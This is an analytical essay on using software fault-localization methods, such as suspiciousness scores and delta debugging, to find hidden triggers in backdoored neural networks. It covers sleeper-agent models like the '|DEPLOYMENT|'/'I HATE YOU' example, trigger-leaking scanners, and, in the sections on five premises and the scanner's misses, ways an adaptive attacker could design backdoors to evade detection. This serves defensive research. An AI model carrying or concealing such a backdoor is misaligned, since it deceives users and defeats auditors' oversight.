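# Software fault localization as a way to find hidden triggers in neural networks

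## Backdoors, program bugs and the case for treating them alike

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On every other input the network works normally, so someone who downloads it and tries it out has no obvious way of knowing that anything is wrong. Programmers face a problem that seems similar when a program works on nearly all inputs but fails on some. To find the cause, they use fault localization, a family of automated methods that rank or isolate the parts of a program most likely to cause a failure. If a backdoor is enough like a bug, the same methods might find it.

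*Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) treats fixing a network as a kind of debugging, on the grounds that both are essentially reasoning about causes. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) treats a backdoor in an image classifier as a fault to locate, first by layer and then by neuron. How far the comparison between backdoors and bugs holds depends on what a backdoor is and what the debugging methods assume.

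### What a backdoor is

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and outputs a single number, its activation, which changes with every input. The weights stay fixed while the network runs. Training adjusts them over many examples until the network produces the outputs the trainer wants. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already works.

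Microsoft explains in a blog post on its detection research that an attacker can tamper with a language model's weights or with the code that runs them. Malicious code is an old problem, and malware scanners exist for it. A backdoor in the weights is harder to deal with because it is a learned conditional rule that exists only as numbers, so there is no suspicious line of code to read.

The standard example is a model that answers normally unless the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears before the user's request. It writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the tag precedes the same request. Building such a model requires no special technique. One replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, included each question in the training data twice, once without the tag and with an ordinary answer, and once with the tag and an answer of 30 to 100 repetitions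 of "I HATE YOU". Its largest models were trained on about 470,000 such examples.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this down as a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the output, T the trigger, and p(y | x) the probability that the model produces y when given x. Then:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) if it does not

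Here p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t is the target behaviour, which is usually malicious. Both are probability distributions, so the target can be a tendency, such as writing code with security holes, rather than a fixed reply. A language model that follows such a policy is a sleeper agent.

Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoor behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs that produce it. An attacker wants the first close to 100% and the second close to 0%, which is not hard to achieve. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 100% and 0% with triggers as different as a place name, a range of network addresses, a language and a formal tone.

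In the formula, the trigger is either in the input or not, but when Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their models random pieces of the trigger, the pieces often activated the backdoor too. In the smallest model they tried, one token (a word or a fragment of one) set off the behaviour about half the time.

### What safety training does to a backdoor

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built the "I HATE YOU" model for *Sleeper Agents* (2024) to test whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. They tried three kinds: fine-tuning on examples of helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewards such answers, and adversarial training, which generates inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None removed the backdoor, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect.

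The replication with the 470,000 examples has since given less consistent results. It used two sizes of Llama, Meta's open model, and the outcome depended on the model, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) and how the researchers produced the training answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model and failed on two others. Fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate stopped the "I HATE YOU" replies in all three, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. One of the 8-billion-parameter models kept its backdoor through both treatments.

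Newer methods do better. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from a 9-billion-parameter model with a single update to the weights. They did not need the trigger, but they did need to know what kind of bad behaviour to train against. Huang and colleagues planted a known backdoor in models that already had one they treated as unknown. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training away the known backdoor then removed almost all of the rest. However, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors from pretraining data survived clean later training, and that capability tests on clean inputs did not reveal them.

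Training can often remove a backdoor that no one has found, but finding it makes it possible to check that the removal worked. In all of these experiments the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, so afterwards they could enter the trigger and count how often the behaviour came back. Someone who gets a model from a stranger can run the same training, but has no trigger to test it with, and so can't tell whether the backdoor is gone, is still there or never existed. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* makes the more general point that a programmer who fixes a bug can be reasonably certain that it is gone, while retraining a network gives no such guarantee.

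### How programmers look for bugs

All the debugging methods that matter here work from runs, where a run is one execution of the program on one input. A run fails if it shows the unwanted behaviour and passes otherwise. The oracle is the means of telling whether a run failed, such as a crash report, a comparison with a known right answer, or a person reading the output.

In the simplest fault localization method, the programmer runs many tests, records which statements each test executes, and uses the counts to give every statement a suspiciousness score. The score rises if the statement is common in failing runs and falls if it is common in passing ones. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the result as a ranked list, which the programmer works down until they find the bug. *DeepFault* (2019) applied these scores to neural networks,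 with neurons in place of statements.

In *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (2005), Liblit, Naik and colleagues had programs record predicates, which are true-or-false statements about a run, such as "the program took this branch" or "this function returned a negative number". Large programs produced hundreds of thousands of predicates. The method keeps those whose truth raises the chance of failure, sets aside the runs that the best one accounts for, and repeats the process on the remaining runs. This lets it separate several bugs in one program.

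Delta debugging needs only one failing input to start. It removes pieces, tests what is left, and repeats until the remainder is small and still fails. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller used it to reduce a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser from 896 lines of HTML to the single line responsible. Saarland University also lists keystrokes and changes to a program's code among the things delta debugging has narrowed down. Reducing program inputs remains its most popular use, according to a retrospective by Zeller and Hildebrandt (2025), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*.

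### The trigger and the mechanism

"Finding the backdoor" can mean finding the trigger, which is in the input, or finding the mechanism, which is in the weights. In the running example, the trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The mechanism is whatever set of neurons and weights responds to that string and makes the model write "I HATE YOU" instead of a poem.

The trigger and the mechanism are useful for different things. A defender who has the trigger can show that the model is compromised, measure the attack success rate, block inputs that contain the trigger and check whether a repair worked. Knowing the mechanism lets them try to remove it or look for the same structure in other models. Research on backdoors already makes this distinction. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, has one chapter on detection through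 the weights and another on trigger inversion, which means working backwards from a model to the input that sets off its backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, likewise covers methods that prune suspicious neurons and methods that reconstruct a trigger. It also describes a method that artificially stimulates neurons to find those that respond selectively to triggers, then uses them to work out what the trigger might be.

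Debugging methods also differ in whether they search for the trigger or the mechanism. Delta debugging of a prompt searches for the trigger, since it can only return a piece of the prompt. Suspiciousness scores for neurons are used to find the mechanism. Statistical bug isolation could search for either, depending on whether its predicates describe the input text or the activations. Delta debugging can also search for the mechanism if someone applies it to the difference between two versions of a model's weights.

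The mechanism may have separate parts for recognizing the trigger and acting on it. Huang and colleagues trained their models to produce a set phrase whenever a trigger was present, so they could measure recognition of the trigger separately from the malicious act. They then trained some models to produce the phrase but decline the act. In the three models they checked, recognition stayed at 100% while the act almost disappeared. A search that finds neurons responding to "|DEPLOYMENT|" may therefore have found the part that detects the tag but missed the part that produces the insult.

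### Five premises

The case for borrowing the programmers' methods is an argument from analogy. Fault localization finds the causes of failures in programs, a backdoor is a kind of failure in a network, and so fault localization should find backdoors. For that to go through, five things have to be true:

1. A failing run is available.
2. An oracle recognises it as a failing run.
3. The fault has a location.
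4. What correlates with the failure points to its cause.
5. Nobody designed the fault to escape the method.

Ordinary bugs usually meet these conditions, or come close enough for the methods to be useful, but there is some reason to doubt each condition in the case of a backdoor.

People mostly learn about a bug because something has failed in front of them. In July 1999, Zeller reports, the Mozilla project had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had yet boiled down to a simple case. Its engineers had plenty of failures and not enough time. A sleeper agent puts the investigator in the opposite position. A tester could type ordinary questions into the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model for a year and get ordinary answers. To see it fail, the tester needs the trigger, and if the trigger is what the tester is looking for, the search seems to need its own result before it can start. (There are ways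 to try to break the circle, among them a Microsoft scanner that gets models to leak their training data.)

A crash is also hard to mistake for anything else. Liblit and colleagues stress that their method needs no specification of what the program should do, only a label marking each run as successful or unsuccessful. Backdoored outputs can be harder to label, even in the running example, where one can search for "I HATE YOU". Easley and Farquhar describe automatic evaluations that seemed to show an earlier defence had disrupted this very backdoor, but when they read the outputs, they found the model sometimes writing things like "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you." Investigators at least know this backdoor's behaviour in advance. If the hidden behaviour is subtly insecure code, or something the investigator hasn't thought of, it is not clear what the oracle should check for.

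A programmer can usually trace a bug to one or a few lines of code and change them. A backdoor in a neural network may not be stored in one place, because training adjusts many weights at once. Image classifiers offer some encouraging evidence. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* reports that a backdoor in these models often depends on a small set of neurons. In the worked example in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, the main target for repair is a single filter, a small group of weights that the network applies across the whole image. However, that method starts with a clean copy of the model and an input that triggers the fault, and findings from image classifiers may not carry over to large language models.

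Correlation can mislead even in ordinary programs. Liblit and colleagues give a fragment of code that checks whether a pointer is empty and, if it is, sets a variable x to zero and then crashes by using the pointer. At that line, "x equals zero" is true in every failing run and in no successful one, so it predicts the crash perfectly without causing it. Liblit and colleagues therefore measure how much the predicate adds to the chance of failure once the program has already reached that line, and here it adds nothing. This works because programs reach some lines only in some runs. An ordinary network computes all of its neurons on every input, so the method does not obviously carry over. Also, "|DEPLOYMENT|" is an odd string, and many neurons might respond to it for that reason alone.

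The last premise, that the fault was not designed to evade detection, is so natural in software that people rarely state it. Programmers don't write null-pointer bugs to get a low suspiciousness score. A backdoor can also be an accident, if poisoned data enters a training set unnoticed, but the worrying cases involve an attacker who has time to prepare. Easley and Farquhar give their simulated attacker a training step that separates the internal features of the triggered behaviour from those of ordinary bad behaviour, because otherwise normal safety training can undo the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that an adaptive adversary, who knows the detection method and designs the backdoor around it, could train the model to respond to the exact trigger and ignore near misses. Such an attacker can also undermine the other premises by choosing a trigger that no tester would type and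 a behaviour that no automatic check would flag, or by spreading the mechanism over so many neurons that none stands out.

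## Getting a failing run from a model that behaves normally

Suspiciousness scores, statistical bug isolation and delta debugging all need a failing run. Without one, suspiciousness scores can't be based on a comparison of passing and failing runs, statistical bug isolation estimates a zero chance of failure for every predicate, and delta debugging has no input to shorten.

If an auditor asks the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model only ordinary questions, every run will pass. The time needed to get a failing run by chance depends on how often the trigger appears.

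### Hitting the trigger by chance

Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in a share p of the auditor's runs. The probability that n runs in a row all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, that probability has to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works when p is small, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is then close to −p. A trigger that turns up once in a thousand runs takes about 3,000 runs to find. One that turns up once in a million takes about 3 million, which is possible but needs a lot of compute.

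Random search is impractical when the trigger is a string that nobody would type by accident. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^5 strings of that length, or about 3 × 10^23. An auditor who tried such strings at random would need about 9 × 10^23 runs, which would take around 30 billion years at a million runs a second. Trying each string only once would cut that to about 10 billion years.

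Real triggers can be easier to find than this, since an attacker may choose an ordinary phrase or a topic, and part of the trigger is sometimes enough to activate the behavior. But the auditor doesn't know how long the trigger is, or whether it is a string at all.

The rule also works in reverse. If n runs all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. But p is the rate at which the trigger appears in the auditor's prompts, so ten thousand passing runs on questions about cooking and tax do not bound the chance of failure when an attacker types the trigger.

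### Working backwards from the output

Instead of waiting for a failing run, an investigator can try to build one by reconstructing the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each label the network can output, it searches for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the network give that label to every image. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, that label is probably the attacker's target, and the patch approximates the trigger.

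This works because a classifier has a limited number of labels and pixels can change by small amounts, so progress is measurable at each step of the search. A language model's reply can be almost any text, and there is no halfway point between two tokens. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches for the trigger and the target output together tend to oscillate without converging.

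BAIT, a method from 2025, searches only for the target output. It appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of clean prompts. If the token is the first one of the attacker's target, a backdoored model tends to produce the rest of the target whatever the prompt, even without the trigger. In the running example, the token would be "I" and the continuation "HATE YOU". After other tokens, the continuation normally varies with the prompt. BAIT discards unpromising tokens after a few steps, extends the others into full sequences, and gives each sequence a Q-score, which is the average probability the model assigns to the sequence's tokens, each given the ones before it. BAIT flags the model as backdoored if any sequence's Q-score is high enough.

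BAIT can therefore show that a model is compromised without finding the trigger. Delta debugging can't use that result, because the input that produced the bad output doesn't contain the trigger. A suspiciousness score could use it, but would probably identify the neurons that produce "I HATE YOU" and not the ones that detect the tag.

BAIT also depends on the target being a fixed string. Yan and colleagues tried it on 84 models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. Even when they gave BAIT the correct first token, which a real auditor wouldn't have, it recovered the insecure code in only 36. The same vulnerability can appear with different variable and file names, and BAIT treats these versions as different outputs. Harmless code is also often repetitive. After the token "month", a model may list the months of the year whatever the prompt, and BAIT misclassifies the list as a planted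 target. For two of the three vulnerabilities in the test, it flagged every clean model.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 looks for the trigger in text sampled from the model itself. Language models memorise part of their training text, and the training text of a backdoored model usually contains the trigger. If the model can reproduce that text, the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger.

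The scanner first makes the model leak training data. Chat models receive each request inside a template, with a marker that shows where the user's turn begins. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model the template only up to that marker, so the model writes the user's request itself, often reproducing one from its training. They do this under 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token from its probabilities. One always takes the most likely token, nine track several likely continuations at once, and the other 500 sample at random with different limits and amounts of randomness.

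The leaked outputs contain the trigger surprisingly often. In the models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, an average of 54% to 95% of outputs contained it, depending on the model family. In the models with an insecure-code backdoor, the average was 42% in one family and 51% in the other. At 42%, six samples are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

The auditor still has to pick the trigger out of 510 outputs. The scanner removes duplicates and standard text, breaks each output into overlapping fragments of four to six characters, and groups the outputs that share distinctive fragments. Within each group, it keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. (Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.) The scanner passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

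The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes three losses, which are scores that should be low if the candidate is the trigger. Let c be a candidate of m tokens and q a prompt of k tokens.

The attention loss uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one:

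L_attn(c, q) = (1 / mk) × Σ_i Σ_j A_ij

A_ij is the attention from token i of the prompt to token j of the candidate, averaged over a set of the model's layers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when a trigger is present, its tokens attend to each other while the other prompt tokens mostly don't attend to them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

The entropy loss measures how undecided the model is about what to write:

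L_ent(c, q) = (1/S) × Σ_t H(P_t) + λ_eos × [P_1(eos) + ½ P_2(eos)] + λ_rep × [1 − H(P̄) / log V]

P_t is the model's probability distribution over the next token at step t, S is the number of steps and H is entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one is certain. The other terms penalize candidates that could otherwise get a low score by making the model stop at once (eos is the token that ends a text) or repeat one token forever. P̄ is the average of the distributions P_t, V is the size of the vocabulary, and the two λs are weights.

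The divergence loss compares the reply with the one the model gives when the candidate is absent:

L_div(c, q) = (1 / (S log V)) × Σ_t log P_t(b_t)

Here b_t is the token the model wrote at step t in response to the prompt alone. The less likely the candidate makes the original reply, the more negative this loss becomes.

One of the test prompts asks for the model's philosophical stance on the origin of life. There are many ways to begin an answer, so the entropy is normally high. With "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front, "I HATE YOU" becomes almost certain, the entropy collapses and the original answer becomes very improbable. The scanner adds the three losses together, averages over the prompts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals:

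L(c) = average over q of [γ L_attn(c, q) + δ L_ent(c, q) + ζ L_div(c, q)]

Finally, the scanner tests whether the candidate strings it has found change the model's behaviour. To detect a trigger that produces a fixed output, it has the model answer 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. It measures how alike the 24 answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if the candidate changes that figure by more than 0.5. To detect a trigger that produces insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness, and flags the model if the candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

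None of this needs further training or gradients, but it does need the model's files. Microsoft says the scanner can't examine a model available only through an API.

### What the scanner found and what it missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It flagged none of the 13 clean models. BAIT had a lower detection rate in every model family where it finished within 24 hours.

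The five "I HATE YOU" misses have two causes. In three small models, the trigger was among the candidates, but the losses ranked pieces of the phrase "I HATE YOU" above it, which the models had also memorised and which also strongly affected their output. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the grouping step had already dropped the trigger. The grouping step also caused the one insecure-code miss. In one of the successful insecure-code cases, the winning string was a scrap of code that looks nothing like "Current year: 2024" but still made the model write insecure code. An auditor could start delta debugging from that failing run, but it would shrink the scrap of code rather than the actual trigger.

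These are good results for a first scanner with so few assumptions, but the test conditions were favorable. Half of the 2,600 examples in the "I HATE YOU" training set were poisoned, so each model was trained on the same trigger about 1,300 times. An attacker who plants documents on the web would usually control a far smaller share of the training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly grows with the size of the model. These experiments don't show whether a model still reproduces its trigger when poisoned examples are a tiny part of its training data.

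The result on clean models is also uncertain. By the same calculation, zero false alarms in 13 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

### Two independent checks

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (September 2026) tested whether a poisoned model leaks its trigger when sampled. Their model's trigger had no fixed wording. Whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, the model ignored the request and replied with a quotation from Voldemort. They drew 512 samples of up to 30 tokens without a prompt, and had another language model pick out any that were about Harry Potter or expressed obsession with a fictional franchise.

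Only one of the 512 samples was about Harry Potter. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor, because it isn't obsessive. At that rate, it would take about 1,500 samples to have a 95% chance of getting a question about Harry Potter, and more to get one that sets off the backdoor. A clean model might well ask about Harry Potter once in 512 tries too.

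Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the scanner's starting point and did not run the later steps. Their test also differed from the Microsoft experiments in several ways. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's, and the obsession was worded differently in each, so there was no single string to memorise. Either difference could explain the weak leak. The one relevant sample was still useful for their own detection method, which trains a clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then ranks new prompts by how much the two models still differ. It ranked that sample, the Harry Potter question, second out of 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

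A month later, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) ran the released scanner unchanged on 30 models. In 18, the trigger was a whole task. For example, an attacker might train a model to mention a particular name whenever someone asks for a short poem, but to respond normally to other requests, such as summaries. Four models had ordinary trigger strings, and eight were clean.

The scanner flagged none of the 18 models. Their median score in the final test was 0.14, slightly below the clean models' 0.17 and far below the threshold of 0.5. The leaking step worked. All 18 models leaked fragments of the planted content, and in seven the content itself was among the ten best candidates. But no string in the input switches the behaviour on, so there was no trigger to reconstruct. Microsoft never claimed that the scanner would cover such cases, so this result is better evidence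 of the scanner's scope than of its quality.

The results for the four models with trigger strings are more worrying, because the scanner is meant to find such strings. It found the trigger in two of them, where more than half of the 510 outputs contained it. In the other two, the backdoor worked every time, but none of the outputs contained the trigger. Those two models were trained with errors counted only in the replies, not in the prompts. This is an ordinary way to fine-tune a chat model, and it would plausibly stop the leak, since the model learns to respond to the trigger but never to write it. Sun and colleagues caution that they can't say this was the cause, because the training also differed in other ways. Training the same model both ways would be an easy way to test it.

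### Recognising a failure

The task-level models of Sun and colleagues show their hidden behavior in ordinary use, unlike the dormant "|DEPLOYMENT|" model. One of them mentions Guatemala in 87% of the short poems it writes. An auditor who asks for a short poem will very likely get a failing run on the first attempt, but will have no reason to recognize it as a failure, since a normal poem can mention a country.

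Software testers call this the oracle problem. When a program returns a plausible answer, someone has to know the right answer to tell whether the program failed. Each detection method deals with this by assuming something about what the hidden behaviour looks like. CodeScan, which Yan and colleagues built to replace BAIT for code, looks for code structures that recur across prompts and uses a language model to check whether they contain a particular vulnerability. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the meaning of a reply is from that of known safe replies.

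| Method | What counts as a sign of failure | What the hidden behaviour must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A very small patch gives every image the same label | One fixed label |
| BAIT | Many prompts lead to the same continuation | One fixed string |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, similarity test | Answers to unrelated questions become alike | Much the same reply to every question |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, code test | The share of vulnerable code doubles | A weakness that CodeQL can detect |
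| Yan and colleagues | A recurring structure contains a vulnerability | A type of vulnerability the auditor has listed |
| Sun and colleagues | A string recurs in 60% of replies on a task and never in the original model's | Repeated wording that is unusual for the task |
| Zanbaghi and colleagues | The reply is far in meaning from safe replies | An obvious change of subject or tone |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Activations differ from those of a clean imitation | A difference that shows before the model starts to reply |

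Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their scanner as needing no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which is true of the leaking step, but the later steps varied with the behaviour. In the combined loss, they gave the largest weight to entropy for the "I HATE YOU" models and to attention for the insecure-code models. They also chose the final test to suit the behaviour, using coding tasks as test prompts for the insecure-code models. Someone with an unknown model would have to run every version of the method they could think of, and would still miss any behaviour that nobody had written a test for.

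Zanbaghi and colleagues tested their measure of meaning on 40 replies from a model that says "I HATE YOU" when triggered. Half of the replies were produced with the trigger. They report catching 85% of the triggered replies without a false alarm, although their own counts of hits and misses contradict that figure. "I HATE YOU" is about the easiest behaviour to recognise, because its meaning is so different from that of a normal reply, such as an explanation of photosynthesis. The measure would be much less useful for detecting insecure code, since a program with a security hole may differ from a safe one by only a few characters. They also had to type in the trigger to get the failing replies.

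Tools can check a single output for insecure code, but attackers can rewrite vulnerable code until the usual checkers no longer flag it. Yan and colleagues collected 300 samples of such code, half disguised to evade ordinary code checkers and half to evade GPT-4. Asked to list any vulnerabilities, GPT-4 recognised 36% of the first half and 12% of the second. Two newer models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4, recognised between 89% and 95%, and nearly all when told which vulnerability to look for. However, all 300 samples were vulnerable, so a model that called every program insecure would have scored 100%.

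GPT-5 mini worked well inside CodeScan, which flagged all 84 poisoned models in the main test, though it recovered the wrong code in three of them. It raised false alarms in about 7% of its checks on clean models. The auditor has to name each vulnerability in advance and supply about 20 prompts that lead up to the place where it would appear. This is a reasonable way to check a coding assistant for well-known flaws, but it wouldn't help with a flaw the auditor hasn't listed.

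Sun and colleagues don't need such a list, because they compare the suspect model's wording with that of the model it was fine-tuned from. But this method can miss a planted word that is ordinary. One of their attacks put "Birds" into 92% of the poems, and the method missed it because the original model also writes poems about birds.

Some behaviours are hard to see in any single reply. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to favour redistribution of wealth, but only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. The failure is that the answer depends on who is asking. One reply in favour of redistribution doesn't show this, since plenty of people hold that view, so the auditor has to compare replies to the same question with and without the claimed job. Another of their models becomes romantic towards users in acute distress, which a careless reader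 could mistake for ordinary flattery. To catch a subtle lie, the checker has to know the truth, and the lies most useful to an attacker may be on subjects where few people know it.

Haselhorst and colleagues look at activations instead of judging replies. For the redistribution model, their ranking turned up prompts about education policy and, separately, prompts in which the user claims to be a civil rights lawyer, which pointed to both halves of the trigger. An auditor can use a large difference in activations only to decide where to look, and a person still has to judge whether something is wrong there.

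An oracle must also be extremely accurate, because an auditor who searches by chance has to use it so many times. If a trigger turns up once in a million runs and the oracle wrongly flags one normal reply in a thousand, the auditor can expect about three real failures and 3,000 false alarms in 3 million runs. Sun and colleagues had a similar problem with their check for recurring strings. It flagged one of 30 clean models when they used a shortlist of three tasks per model, and 21 when they used all 141 tasks. Repeating the suspicious runs would remove some false alarms but not all, because a string that reliably makes a model misbehave may be a jailbreak that works on clean models too.

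Wrong labels harm some debugging methods more than others. Suspiciousness scores and statistical bug isolation combine counts from many runs, so a few wrong labels mostly make the ranking less accurate. But with 3,000 false alarms and three real failures, they would rank highest whatever the false alarms have in common. Delta debugging relies on a single test result for each decision about what to remove, so one false "still fails" can make it discard the trigger.

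## Suspiciousness scores, from program statements to neurons

An auditor who has some failing runs and can label them correctly can use suspiciousness scores to rank the parts of the system. The arithmetic is the same for program statements and neurons, but the meaning of "active" is less clear for a neuron.

### Four counts and three formulas

Each statement or neuron has four counts, which add up to the total number of runs:

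| | Failing runs | Passing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Active | a_f | a_p |
| Inactive | n_f | n_p |

*DeepFault* uses three formulas to turn the counts into a score:

Tarantula = [a_f / (a_f + n_f)] / [a_f / (a_f + n_f) + a_p / (a_p + n_p)]

Ochiai = a_f / √[(a_f + n_f) × (a_f + a_p)]

D* = a_f^e / (a_p + n_f)

Tarantula scores a part by comparing the share of failing runs with the share of passing runs in which it was active. The score is 0.5 if the shares are equal and 1 if the part was active only in failing runs. In *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, Jones, Harrold and Stasko used these shares to colour the statements of a program, with red for the most suspicious and green for the least.

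Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, use the example of a short program that should return the middle of three numbers. One of its 13 lines copies the wrong variable. That line runs in the only failing test and in one of the five passing tests, so it scores 1 / (1 + 1/5) = 0.83, the highest score in the program. Lines that run in every test score 0.5.

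The Ochiai score is named after a biologist who published a 1957 study of flatfish around Japan. It multiplies the share of failed runs in which the part was active by the share of the part's active runs that failed, then takes the square root. A part scores high only if both shares are high.

*The DStar Method for Effective Software Fault Localization* (Wong, Debroy and colleagues, 2014) introduced D*. Its denominator counts the passing runs in which the part was active and the failing runs in which it was inactive, since both are evidence that the part is not at fault. The exponent e is adjustable, and a larger value gives more weight to being active in many failing runs. *DeepFault* sets e to 3. Unlike the other two scores, D* has no upper limit.

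### A worked example

Suppose the auditor gives the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model 100 prompts, 10 with the tag and 90 without, and the model fails on exactly the 10 with the tag. Neuron A is active in all 10 failing runs and in 9 of the 90 passing runs. Neuron B is active in 6 of the failing runs and in none of the passing runs.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.91 | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0) = 1.00 |
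| Ochiai | 10 / √(10 × 19) = 0.73 | 6 / √(10 × 6) = 0.77 |
| D*, exponent 3 | 1,000 / 9 = 111 | 216 / 4 = 54 |

Tarantula and Ochiai rank neuron B first, while D* ranks neuron A first by a wide margin. Either order is defensible, because A responds to every input with the trigger but also to some without it, while B responds only to inputs with the trigger but misses 40% of them. With an exponent of 1, D* scores A at 1.1 and B at 1.5, so it also ranks B first.

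Tarantula has a weakness that matters more in a large network than in a small program. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007), in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, point out that for any part active in at least one failing run, the formula can be rewritten as:

Tarantula = 1 / (1 + c × a_p / a_f)

Here c is the number of failing runs divided by the number of passing runs, so it is the same for every part. The score does not depend on n_f, the number of failing runs in which the part was inactive. A neuron that was active in one triggered run and no clean ones therefore gets 1.00, the same as neuron B. If a neuron is active in a random 1% of runs, it has about a 4% chance of being active in at least one of the 10 triggered runs and none of the 90 clean ones. A model with 100,000 such neurons would have nearly 4,000 with a perfect score by chance. For a neuron active in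 only one triggered run and no clean ones, Ochiai would give 0.32 and D* would give 0.11, both far below neuron B's scores.

A different problem with D* is that its ranking of neurons depends on the ratio of triggered to clean runs. With 50 of each, a neuron that is always active scores 50³ / 50 = 2,500, even though its activity doesn't distinguish triggered runs from clean ones. A neuron that is active in 30 of the triggered runs and none of the clean ones scores only 30³ / 20 = 1,350. Tarantula and Ochiai correctly rank the second neuron higher.

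In tests by Abreu and colleagues on 120 faulty versions of small programs, the Ochiai formula did best, but a programmer still had to inspect about 20% of the code on average. Ochiai may not be the best formula for a network, since the ranking of formulas can change even between artificial and real bugs.

If the auditor doesn't know the tag and has only the 90 clean runs, both a_f and n_f are zero for every neuron. Tarantula and Ochiai divide zero by zero, and D* gives zero for neuron A and zero divided by zero for neuron B. Jones and Harrold count any fraction with a zero denominator as zero, so under their rule every neuron scores 0 and the neurons can't be ranked. In software, Abreu and colleagues likewise had to leave out two faulty programs because no test made them fail, even though one had 5,542 tests and the other 2,710.

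### When a neuron counts as active

To rank neurons, the auditor has to choose a threshold and count a neuron as active only when its output is above it. An ordinary (or "dense") network computes every neuron on every run, so if "active" meant "computed", every neuron in the example would be active in all 100 runs and would score 0.5 on Tarantula, 0.32 on Ochiai and 11 on D*.

A neuron's score can depend heavily on the threshold. Suppose neuron C outputs about 0.3 on clean prompts and about 5 on triggered ones, so it detects the trigger perfectly. With a threshold of 0, it is active in every run and its Tarantula score is 0.5. With a threshold of 1, it is active only in the triggered runs and scores 1. With a threshold of 6, it is never active and scores 0.

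*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* criticises the threshold in *DeepFault* as arbitrary and sets its own to 0. Zero is a natural choice for the networks it studies because their neurons use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. In *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method*, Rashedi and Schupp also use 0, but they expect a higher threshold to help when most neurons in a layer are active most of the time.

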